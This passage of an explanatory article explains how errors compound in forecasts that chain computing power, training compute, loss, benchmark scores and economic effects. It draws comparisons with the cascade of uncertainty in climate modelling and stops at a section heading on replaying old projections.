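# Error propagation in forecasts that run from computing power to AI capability

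## The chain from chips to economic effects

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) begin with computer chips. The forecaster projects how much computing power ("compute") money will buy, estimates how much of it developers will use to train one AI model, infers how capable that model will be, and finally predicts the effect on jobs or national income. A forecast of this kind is a *forecasting chain*, a series of conversions called *links*, each of which takes the previous quantity as its input.

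Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy is the best-known early example. Cotra compared projected training compute with estimates of the computing done by the human brain, and estimated a median date of around 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. In 2023, Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. The research institute Epoch AI then built *GATE* (2025), a simulation that runs from investment in chips to economic output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the think tank RAND, surveys these methods for national policymakers, investors and heads of laboratories who plan research. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked it. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes that the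 laboratories already use formulas relating compute to model quality to guide their research and investment.

### The links and their units

Forecasters divide the work in different ways, and some skip a step. Set out in full, the chain has six links.

| Link | What goes in | What comes out | Unit | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip trends | Past prices, speeds and energy use | Computing speed that a dollar or a watt will buy | Operations per second, per dollar or per watt | Price and performance records |
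| Chip stock | Chip trends, spending, power supply | All AI chips sold | Chips, expressed as Nvidia H100s | Company accounts, disclosures, analysts' estimates |
| Largest training run | Chip stock, and the share of it that goes to one run | Training compute | Operations (FLOP) | Developers' disclosures and outside estimates |
| Loss | Training compute, data, quality of methods | Average error in predicting text | Points of loss | Controlled training experiments |
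| Benchmark scores | Loss, or compute directly | Performance on tests | Per cent correct, or index points | Experiments on families of models; regressions over released models |
| Economic effects | Performance on tests | Change in productivity, employment or output | Per cent | Workplace trials, surveys, growth models |

Forecasting chip trends requires little input besides the date. The forecaster fits a steady rate to past prices and speeds and extends it, as engineers have done with Moore's law since 1965. Korinek states that law in economic terms as a doubling of microprocessor efficiency every two years. The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *GATE* gives the speed of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, as about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and its price as roughly $30,000. Running continuously for a year, the chip would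 perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP. A FLOP is an amount of work and FLOP per second is a speed, but even specialists mix them up, as in a *GATE* footnote that defines FLOP as FLOP per second.

The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Forecasters often express such rates in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 49% a year is 0.17 OOM a year, and an error of 0.3 OOM is a factor of about two. The energy efficiency of leading machine-learning hardware improves by 40% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

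Cheaper chips add to the stock of computing power only when somebody buys them, and most of the growth in training runs has come from higher spending. Korinek calculates that the compute of leading training runs, which doubled every six months, grew sixteenfold in two years. Moore's law accounts for a factor of two, so larger budgets must account for the remaining factor of eight. Analysts add up chips of different makes in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million.

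No company publishes that total. For Nvidia, Epoch AI combines reported revenue ($102.3 billion from computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025) with estimated chip prices. Because Nvidia does not consistently report sales by chip, Epoch AI uses the company's earnings commentary to divide the result among chip models. Epoch AI notes that gaps in the older data matter little, since the stock is growing so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of it. The choice of unit can matter more. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026 estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year in which rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two forecasters who count the same chips can therefore start from quite different growth rates.

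Training is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. The *final training run* is the run that produces the released model, and *training compute* is the number of FLOP it uses. Epoch AI has estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run it knew of at the time. That would take 16,000 H100s a year at full rated speed. It is about a tenth of one per cent of what 15 million H100s could do in a year, so the size of the largest run depends heavily on how many chips one company owns and how it splits them between the final run, experiments and customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes data on the training compute of models since 2024 as scarce.

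The next conversion goes from compute to *pretraining loss*. In pretraining, a language model reads a large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually followed. For example, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 1.39 if it was one quarter. The pretraining loss is the average over the whole text, and lower is better. No model can reduce it to zero, because people's next words are not fully predictable. If the lowest possible loss were 1.7 and a model had reached 2.0, its *reducible loss*, the part that more compute can still remove, would be 0.3.

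A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that gives loss, or another measure, as a function of model size, data and compute. Suppose each doubling of compute removed a tenth of the reducible loss, so that 0.3 fell to 0.27, then to 0.243. Economists would describe this relation by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in a link's output for a one per cent change in its input, which here is about −0.15. Cunningham and colleagues still regard the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, as the basic model of this step, but it covers only pretraining. Laboratories now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model receives reward for solving tasks, and they have not published most of their scaling laws for that phase.

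Better methods also lower loss at a given compute. *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. One measure that Cunningham and colleagues use is the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Better methods had cut that time by a factor of 700 by 2026. *Effective compute* is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. By that measure, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would count as 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2019 terms. Korinek multiplies a fourfold yearly rise in physical compute by a 2.5-fold yearly gain from better methods to get a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute, or one OOM a year.

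Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so the chain continues to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. According to Sarma and colleagues, the score on one benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024. Because percentages bunch up near 100, analysts often convert them to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A score of 50% becomes zero, 44% becomes −0.24 and 86% becomes 1.8.

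Because models soon reach top scores on any single test, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to combine many tests into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such scale, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it in September 2026. Another measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR estimated a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

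Economic effects are the last link in the chain and are measured in per cent. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, over 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters often fail to distinguish three events: a capability first exists, companies build it into products and workflows, and productivity or employment measurably shifts. Benchmark scores are evidence about the first event, while economic forecasts concern the third. *GATE* maps effective compute directly to the share of work tasks that AI can perform, without using loss or benchmark scores as intermediate steps. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence of how much a given gain in capability raises national output.

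### Why forecasters start from compute

Forecasters favor compute because they can count it. Sarma and colleagues say a main strength of compute-based models is that they rest on measurable physical quantities, along with the need for forecasters to write down their assumptions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates the question of how much compute there will be from the question of how it will turn into capability, and treats the first as the tractable one because compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or more. *GATE* makes a stronger claim, that few factors predict AI progress at scale as well as compute adjusted for better software. Some frameworks define advanced AI by a FLOP count, which an official can check more easily than intelligence. Sarma and colleagues consider this useful but crude, since the same compute can yield different capabilities and a developer can keep a training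 run just under a threshold.

Growth in computing power has not been entirely smooth. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The two rates cannot both continue for long, because a single run would take up an ever larger share of the world's new chips.

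### Parameter error, structural error and noise

A forecast can be wrong for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimates they feed into their model are uncertain and, separately, that the model itself may be misspecified.

*Parameter error* is a wrong number in the right formula. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Over three years, compute would grow by a factor of 125 at the central rate, 64 at the low rate and 216 at the high rate. The high and low results differ by about half an order of magnitude, and the gap widens with each further year. More and better data would narrow it.

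*Structural error* comes from a wrong or incomplete formula, and more data of the same sort will not fix it. For example, the formula for effective compute multiplies compute by a single efficiency figure, as if a better method helped small and large runs equally. *GATE* lists this simplification among its limitations. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining methods improved by 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models. If those estimates are right, someone who measures efficiency on small runs and applies it to large ones will be off by a factor of about 13 after five years, however careful the measurements.

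*Noise* is the scatter that remains when both the formula and its numbers are right. The 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar was uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, a period in which steady 49% growth would have raised it by a factor of 1.8. It then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. What counts as noise depends on the formula, though, so a forecaster who modelled the release dates of new chips could have predicted part of this pattern.

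Error ranges in published forecasts usually cover uncertainty in a formula's numbers and scatter in the data, but seldom the possibility that the formula itself is wrong. For instance, Epoch AI's interval of fourfold to sixfold describes the rate of exponential growth, not whether growth will stay exponential. Analysts can look for this kind of structural error with a *back-test*, in which they fit a method to data up to a past date, such as 2020, and score its forecasts against what came after.

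### From the first link to the last

The early part of the chain has a reputation for reliability because of industrial regularities such as Moore's law, but accurate forecasts of chips may not lead to accurate forecasts of economic effects. A forecaster who knew the price and speed of every chip in 2030 would still have to work out how many chips companies will buy, how they will use them, what loss and scores the resulting models will reach, and what firms will do with those models. Each step adds its own errors and may also shrink or enlarge the error it receives, depending on its elasticity.

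A *structural model* forecasts progress by modelling its causes link by link. *Direct extrapolation* avoids most of the links by extending the past trend of a capability measure over time without modelling its causes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes such an extrapolation to October 2028, but notes that the trend line doesn't account for what drives it, so a slowdown in training compute, or AI systems that speed up research, could bend it without warning. A structural model can include either event, but it requires five further conversions after the chip forecast, any of which may be wrong.

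## How errors combine along a chain

Errors along a forecasting chain are easiest to combine when every link is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, which is how forecasters usually draw trends in chips, compute and loss.

### The variance formula

Take a chain of three links and write every quantity as a logarithm to base ten, so that an error of 1 is one OOM:

x₁ = a₁ + e₁

x₂ = a₂ + b₂x₁ + e₂

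x₃ = a₃ + b₃x₂ + e₃

The a's are constants, b₂ and b₃ are elasticities, and each e is the fresh error that its link contributes. The first line has no input because the forecaster starts from the date, which carries no error. Suppose that the forecaster knows the constants and elasticities exactly. The best forecast sets every e to zero, and so it misses x₁ by e₁. It misses x₂ by b₂e₁ + e₂, because the second link multiplies the incoming error by its elasticity before adding a new one. Putting that into the last line gives the error at the end of the chain:

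d = b₂b₃e₁ + b₃e₂ + e₃

Every elasticity that comes after an error multiplies it, and no earlier elasticity touches it. The variance of an error is its average squared size, and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation (σ), is its typical size. If the three errors average zero and have nothing to do with one another, their cross-products average zero as well, which leaves

Var(d) = (b₂b₃)²σ₁² + b₃²σ₂² + σ₃²

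If the errors are related, the forecaster must add twice each covariance, the average product of two errors, weighted by their multipliers:

2b₂b₃²·cov(e₁, e₂) + 2b₂b₃·cov(e₁, e₃) + 2b₃·cov(e₂, e₃)

The same pattern holds for longer chains. If a link is curved, the formula is an approximation based on the slope at the forecast point, and it works only when the errors are small enough that the link is nearly straight over their range.

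Many of the early links are multiplications, such as dollars spent times operations per dollar. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so these links have an elasticity of one and pass errors on at full size. An elasticity between −1 and 1 shrinks errors. If reducible loss has an elasticity of −0.15 with respect to compute, a tenfold error in compute shifts that loss by a factor of only 1.4. The minus sign doesn't affect the size of the error because the formula squares the elasticity.

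Although the flat link shrinks the error, it shrinks the expected progress by the same proportion, so the forecast is no more accurate relative to the change it predicts. Small errors introduced at the flat link also matter a lot. An error of 0.05 OOM in reducible loss, about 12%, affects later links as much as an error of 0.33 OOM in compute, which is a factor of more than two. A steep link afterwards enlarges both errors.

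Whether a link counts as steep depends partly on the scale. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares six models' scores on the MMLU test with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope linking the two tests was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. The paper also compares two successive versions of METR's time-horizon suite. Across the seven systems measured on both, the slope on a logarithmic scale was 1.21, so an error of 0.30 OOM on the old version would become 0.36 OOM on the new one. A forecaster who joins the two series end to end therefore adds a link to the chain, perhaps without noticing.

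### Errors that wander and errors in the growth rate

Errors also depend on how far ahead the forecast reaches. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out this dependence for technologies whose costs fall exponentially. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady drift μ plus a random shock n. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes, writes the estimate as μ̂, and extends it τ years ahead. The forecast error is then

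τ(μ − μ̂) + (the sum of τ future shocks)

The sum of shocks is a wandering error. If the yearly shocks are independent and each has variance K², their sum has variance τK², so the typical error grows with the square root of time. The other part comes from the wrong growth rate. An average of m shocks has variance K²/m, and multiplying the mistake by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Together they give

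K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes as data, the bracket equals 1.2 after one year, 10 after five years and 100 after twenty. Error in the estimated growth rate accounts for a sixth of the variance after one year, half after five and four-fifths after twenty. Its share is half whenever the forecast covers as many years as the past data. More past data reduces only this part of the variance.

The forecaster must also estimate K, and a short record makes that estimate less reliable. When Farmer and Lafond measure squared errors in units of the estimated variance, the expected squared error rises by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five past changes and 1.07 for thirty.

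Their model assumes that every shock is permanent. The older method of fitting a straight line through the logarithms assumes that a bad year does not affect the next one, so if the slope is known, the error does not grow at all. The stall in chip performance per dollar after 2023 looks more like a temporary shock of this kind, since a new generation of chips soon made up the lost ground. The growth rate itself may also drift, and Farmer and Lafond note that squared errors can then grow faster than τ². If the growth rate takes an independent random step each year, a step in the first year changes growth in every later year, and the variance grows roughly with the cube of time.

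Uncertainty about the growth rate matters most for algorithmic efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes estimates of its progress as highly uncertain because there is too little data on training efficiency, savings when models run and changes in model design. If progress continued at the upper bound of current estimates, the same capabilities would need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030, a range one OOM wide. Published central estimates also differ. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, while Korinek uses 2.5 times. This difference of 0.15 OOM a year compounds to a factor of more than five after five years.

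### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, though the growth-rate error is the same size as that last disagreement. A forecaster's central forecast is that the best model will score 50% on some benchmark five years from now. Four supply-side quantities have errors, measured in orders of magnitude: performance per dollar (0.15), spending (0.15), the share of computing power that goes to the largest run (0.20), and the fraction of rated speed that the chips achieve (0.15). The errors are independent, and all error figures are one standard deviation, so about two-thirds of outcomes fall within that distance of the central value.

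| Step | Calculation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | √(0.15² + 0.15² + 0.20² + 0.15²) | 0.33 OOM |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency, wrong by 0.15 OOM a year | 5 × 0.15 | 0.75 OOM |
| Effective compute | √(0.33² + 0.75²) | 0.82 OOM |
| Reducible loss, at an elasticity of 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.82 | 0.12 OOM |
| Benchmark score, at 10 log-odds per OOM of loss | 10 × 0.123 | 1.23 log-odds |
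| The same, with scatter of 0.8 log-odds at the benchmark link | √(1.23² + 0.8²) | 1.47 log-odds |

Without the scatter at the last link, the forecast ranges from 23% to 77%. Including the scatter widens the range to about 19% to 81%.

Because the errors are squared before they are added, the largest ones carry the most weight. The growth-rate error contributes 59% of the final variance, the scatter at the benchmark link 30%, and the four supply errors together 11%. Perfect knowledge of chips, budgets and the size of the largest run would narrow the range only from 19–81% to 20–80%. This ranking depends on the numbers chosen. With a growth-rate error of 0.03 OOM a year, the supply side would contribute almost five times as much variance as algorithmic efficiency.

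The same error in log-odds gives a different range of percentages when the central forecast changes. If the central forecast were 90%, an error of 1.47 log-odds either way would give a range of about 68% to 97%. The range extends further below 90% than above it because a given change in log-odds moves the percentage less as it approaches 100%.

The example understates the forecast's uncertainty because it assumes that the four supply errors are independent of each other and that the total supply error is independent of the efficiency error. If all four supply errors had the same cause and moved together, they would add up to 0.65 OOM instead of 0.33. A fall in investors' confidence, for example, would cut both spending and the size of the largest run, and several errors in Cotra's 2020 forecast did go in the same direction. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models algorithmic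 progress as a product of research that uses compute for experiments, so in its model a shortfall in chips slows both compute growth and algorithmic progress. With a correlation of 0.5 between the supply error and the efficiency error, the total error in the example rises from 0.82 to 0.96 OOM.

Related errors can also partly cancel in the total. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's reported revenue among chip models, so an overestimate for one model leads to an underestimate for another.

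Correlated errors also limit how much a forecaster gains from more measurements. Costa found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit came from METR's time-horizon programme, and warned that shared tasks, protocols and model-fitting choices can produce correlated errors. As an illustration, if any two of those 52 errors had a correlation of 0.3, their average would still have 31% of the variance of a single error, compared with 2% if the errors were independent.

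The example also treats the elasticities as known. The effect of an error in an elasticity grows with distance from the data, just as the effect of an error in a growth rate grows with time. Suppose that the elasticity of loss is 0.15 ± 0.02, and that effective compute will grow by 5 OOMs beyond the runs used to estimate that elasticity. This adds 5 × 0.02 = 0.10 OOM of uncertainty in loss, almost as much as all the earlier sources combined, and widens the final range to about 15–85%.

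Researchers have little data for estimating such slopes. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% time horizon. All seven are closed models, and their developers did not choose them as a sample. For the change of METR versions, the 95% interval on the slope is 1.02 to 1.39. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of one would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

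### From amounts to dates

Many forecasts end in a date. If a quantity now stands at x₀ on the logarithmic scale, grows by g OOMs a year, and must reach a threshold R, it will arrive in

T = (R − x₀)/g

years. To turn an error in the amount into an error in the date, divide it by annual growth. With effective compute growing by one OOM a year, as in Korinek's calculation, an error of 0.82 OOM is worth about ten months. For small, independent errors in the threshold, the starting point and the growth rate, the variance of the date is

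(σ_R² + σ₀² + T²σ_g²)/g²

Here uncertainty about the threshold can far outweigh the other errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the threshold is eight OOMs away and uncertain by 3 OOMs, growth is one OOM a year with an error of 0.15, and the starting point is uncertain by 0.33 OOM. The typical error in the date is 3.25 years. Removing all doubt about the starting point reduces it only to 3.23 years. A forecast such as Cotra's, which uses estimates of the brain's computing, needs a threshold of this kind, and records of chip prices cannot help to locate it.

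When compute grows more slowly, any error measured in OOMs becomes a larger error in years. A three-OOM uncertainty about the threshold spans three years if compute grows by one OOM a year, but six years if it grows by half an OOM a year. Slower growth also delays the forecast date. Using OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds in one scenario, which it describes as mainly illustrative, that AI able to do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

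Fast progress does not guarantee precise dates. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster falls in cost also have larger yearly shocks. On their fitted line, a typical shock equals 1.2 years of progress for a technology whose cost falls by about 5% a year, and 0.8 years for one whose cost falls by 39% a year. Measured in cost, the second shock is about seven times as large.

Equal errors in the growth rate also shift the arrival date by unequal amounts. If eight OOMs remain, arrival takes eight years at 1 OOM a year, 6.2 years at 1.3, and 11.4 years at 0.7. The average arrival date is therefore later than the median.

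The mean and median also differ for amounts. An error that is symmetrical in logarithms is lopsided in ordinary units, where a forecast ten times too high misses by much more than one ten times too low. For a normally distributed error of 0.33 OOM, the mean is 1.3 times the median, and for 0.82 OOM it is 5.9 times the median. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs, partly because the mean requires an estimate of the variance and, with an uncertain growth rate, tends to infinity at long horizons. If a link always rises or always falls, applying it to the median input gives the median output, so a forecaster can convert the median loss directly into the median score. This generally doesn't work for means. For example, a model with a median forecast of 90% and an error of 1.47 log-odds has a mean forecast of about 83%. Anyone who treats a median as the expected value, for instance when budgeting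 for chips, will get the wrong total even if the forecast is correct.

### Which measure carries the most information

Suppose that a forecaster could learn the true value of one quantity in the chain before predicting the last. Information theory gives a general answer about which to choose. The mutual information between two quantities, written I(X;Y), is the reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from knowing Y, as the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) define it. Let X be training compute, Y loss and Z the benchmark score. The three form a Markov chain if each depends only on the one before, so that their joint probability factorises:

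p(x, y, z) = p(x)·p(y|x)·p(z|y)

There are two ways to split up what X and Y together reveal about Z:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)

The term I(Z;X|Y) is what compute still adds about the score for someone who already knows the loss. In a Markov chain it is zero, since the loss contains everything about compute that matters for the score. The term I(Z;Y|X) cannot be negative. Setting the two lines equal gives

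I(Z;Y) ≥ I(Z;X)

By the data-processing inequality, a measure nearer to the score in the chain is at least as informative about it as a more distant one, however the distant one is processed. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) proves the result in much the same way and adds the condition for a tie. Here, compute and loss are equally informative only if loss adds nothing about the score once compute is known.

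When the links in a chain are linear and their errors are normally distributed, the correlation between the first and last quantities is the product of the correlations of the links. Five links with a correlation of 0.9 each give a correlation of 0.59, so the first quantity explains only 35% of the variance of the last.

The inequality does not settle whether to forecast from chips or from benchmarks, because it ranks quantities whose values the forecaster knows, and nobody knows the loss of a model trained in 2030. Chip prices may be so much easier to predict years ahead that they remain the better starting point. A published score is also a noisy measure of what a model can do. Costa treats it as the combined result of the model, the test version, the prompting method, the computing budget and the scoring procedure. Compute can therefore add information even when the score is known, because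 it helps distinguish a strong model from a lucky or generous test.

### When an input bypasses a link

The ranking also fails if an early quantity affects a late one by a second route. The same problem arises with surrogate outcomes, which are short-term measures used when the final result would take too long to observe. For example, a trial might record patients' blood pressure after a few months instead of their survival after ten years. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three ways this substitution can go wrong. An unmeasured factor may affect both the treatment and the final outcome, an unmeasured factor may affect both the surrogate and the final outcome, or the treatment may affect the final outcome directly, bypassing the surrogate. The paper's method deals with unmeasured factors but must still assume that there is no direct effect.

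Pretraining loss is open to the same objection. Reinforcement learning uses compute to improve a model's performance on tasks without necessarily lowering its pretraining loss. More computing time for each answer can also raise a score, as Costa points out, even if the underlying system has not changed. To represent such a route, add a term to the last link:

x₃ = a₃ + b₃x₂ + c·x₁ + e₃

A direct route changes the multiplier on the first error from b₂b₃ to b₂b₃ + c, which enlarges that error's effect if c has the same sign as b₂b₃ and offsets it if the sign is opposite. In the invented example, each OOM of effective compute raises the score by 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 log-odds through loss. If a direct route added another 0.5 per OOM, five OOMs of growth would put the score 2.5 log-odds above the forecast, at 92% instead of 50%. A larger sample of losses and scores would not reveal the direct route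 unless the analyst also looked at compute.

*Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) formalizes the trade-off. Assuming that the cause affects the outcome only through the intermediate measure gives an estimate with lower variance. If the assumption is false, the estimate is biased by an amount that depends on the association that remains between cause and outcome after accounting for the intermediate measure. This bias may cancel the benefit of the lower variance. In a forecasting chain, adding loss as an intermediate step can therefore narrow the error range while making the forecast worse.

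### Missing links and changed laws

The variance formula covers only the links the forecaster includes. Leaving a link out has the same effect as giving it an elasticity of one and an error of zero. For example, a chain that goes straight from chip sales to training compute includes no error for chips that sit in a warehouse for lack of electricity. Adding that link widens the forecast's error range, so a short chain can look more precise than a long one merely because it omits more.

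The formula also does not allow for structural error, such as a law that stops holding. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their survey, which largely assumes that investment, scaling and improvement will continue, even if at varying rates. They think a technical plateau, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation could plausibly cause another "AI winter", but they do not analyze that scenario.

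A forecaster can assign a probability to a break in the trend by judgment. In the worked example, suppose effective compute grows by one OOM a year, with a 10% chance that growth stops after two of the five years. A stop would leave compute 3 OOMs below the forecast. This possibility adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81 to a variance of 0.67, which raises the typical error from 0.82 to 1.22 OOMs. The guessed probability now contributes more variance than all the estimated errors in compute and efficiency combined. The standard deviation also describes the outcomes poorly, because they fall into two separate clusters.

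Measuring past forecast errors partly addresses this problem. Farmer and Lafond test their method on historical series that contain several breaks in trend, so the errors they measure include the effect of those breaks, even though their model does not. The approach needs many past forecasts of the same kind. These are available for chips and other industrial products, but Costa's audit has only seven data points for the link from compute to time horizons.

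## What climate projection shows about chained models

Climate scientists have used chains of models to make forecasts since the 1970s, long enough to measure how much uncertainty each step adds and to compare old projections with the temperatures that followed.

### The cascade of uncertainty

A town deciding how high to build a flood wall for the 2080s may rely on a chain of models. The chain begins with assumptions about population, economic growth, energy technology and other features of society, which determine greenhouse gas emissions. A global climate model converts the emissions into changes in temperature and rainfall on a coarse grid. A regional model adds local detail, an impact model turns the rain into river flow, and the town uses the result to choose a height. Researchers can defend several choices at each step, and the choices multiply. Four emissions scenarios, 20 global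 models, five regional models and five river models would give 2,000 projections of river flow.

Climate scientists call this widening a *cascade of uncertainty*. *Navigating Cascades of Uncertainty* (Smith, Wilby and colleagues, 2018) traces the first drawing of it to Stephen Schneider, who labelled it the "uncertainty explosion" in 1983. *Uncertainty in regional climate modelling* (Foley, 2010) cites a 1999 paper by Mitchell and Hulme for the word "cascade". The best-known version, in *Robust adaptation to climate change* (Wilby and Dessai, 2010), is a pyramid that widens at every layer from future society down to the local response.

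In Climate Lab Book's *The cascade of uncertainty in climate projections*, the climate scientist Ed Hawkins objected that the pyramid is a sketch and that a reader could take every layer to be equally important. He redrew the upper layers from actual model runs. He added that a later step can sometimes narrow the range. Heat stress, for example, depends on several weather variables but may be less uncertain than the variables themselves. In the variance formula this would appear as a negative covariance, for instance if the models that run too hot also run too dry.

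The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has drawn the cascade for CMIP6, the sixth round of a project in which laboratories run their models on common scenarios. Its drawing, *The 'cascade of uncertainties' in CMIP6 projections*, has three levels. At the top, a point for each emissions scenario marks the average of all the models. Lines fan out from it to each model's average result, and from there to that model's individual runs. The IPCC repeats the drawing for global temperature, temperature in northern South America and summer rainfall in East Asia, for the middle and end of this century, because the width of each level depends on the place, the variable and the date. Many models have only one run, so the bottom level often looks narrower than it should. The drawing also stops at the global models, so it leaves out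 the later steps to local effects, such as those on a town and its wall.

### Dividing the uncertainty by source

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, worked out how much each of three sources contributes to the uncertainty in climate predictions. Natural variability is how the climate fluctuates without any outside push. Model uncertainty is disagreement among models given the same emissions. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing what people will emit.

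They took 15 global models, each run under three emissions scenarios, and fitted a smooth curve to each of the 45 projections. They treated the curve as the model's response to emissions and the scatter around it as natural variability. The variance between the models' curves under one scenario, averaged over the scenarios, gave model uncertainty. The variance between the three scenarios' averages gave scenario uncertainty. The total is then

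T(t) = V + M(t) + S(t)

where t is the number of years ahead. V stays constant while M and S change with time. Adding the three assumes that they are independent, the same assumption that removes the covariance terms from the variance formula.

In most regions, natural variability accounted for 40–60% of the uncertainty about temperature in the next decade. By the fourth decade, disagreement among models was the largest source of uncertainty almost everywhere and made up more than 70% of the total at high latitudes. By the ninth, the choice of scenario was the largest source over much of the globe. Scenarios hardly matter for about the first 30 years because the climate responds to emissions with a delay.

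The method's first step, fitting a smooth curve to a single run, can count natural swings that last for decades as part of the model's response, because they can look like a trend. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, avoided this by using seven models, each run between 16 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. The average of a model's runs is its response, and the spread between them is natural variability.

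They could then measure the error of the 2009 method by treating the runs of one model as if they came from different models. True model uncertainty was then zero, so any model uncertainty the curve-fitting produced was error. For global temperature, this error peaked at about 10% of total uncertainty around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For temperature over the British Isles, it reached as much as 50%, depending on the model.

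Lehner and colleagues also applied the older method to the CMIP6 models. The shares for ten-year mean temperature, averaged over the map, were as follows, with natural variability calculated here as the remainder.

| Decade | Natural variability | Choice of model | Emissions scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

The shares depend heavily on which set of models is used. In CMIP5, the previous round, the scenario already accounted for 65% in the middle decade and the choice of model for only 26%. Lehner and colleagues attribute the difference to the CMIP6 models disagreeing more about how strongly the climate responds, and to their scenarios diverging from 2014 instead of 2005. Neither reason concerns how much people know about future emissions.

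For rainfall, by contrast, natural variability dominates the uncertainty worldwide in the first decade and remains important in the fourth, particularly outside the tropics. The scenario stays unimportant in most places throughout the century. For winter rainfall near Seattle, natural variability still accounts for more than 70% of the uncertainty in the 2090s. The flaw in the curve-fitting method also matters more for rainfall. In the fourth decade, the method attributes 59% of the uncertainty about local rainfall to differences between models, compared with 34% when the estimate comes from the repeated runs.

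Some of the apparent uncertainty about rainfall comes from uncertainty about temperature, the previous link in the chain. Global rainfall rises roughly in proportion to global temperature, and the CMIP6 models disagree more about temperature than the CMIP5 models did. When Lehner and colleagues compared rainfall at equal levels of warming instead of equal dates, the extra disagreement in CMIP6 disappeared. The conversion from warming to rainfall was as uncertain as before, but the temperature projections fed into it were more uncertain.

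All these shares describe disagreement among projections, which Hawkins and Sutton warn may not match the size of actual errors. If all the models share a mistake, their results will agree and still be wrong. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) also cautions that groups of models explore only a limited range of the uncertainty.

### Replaying old projections with observed inputs

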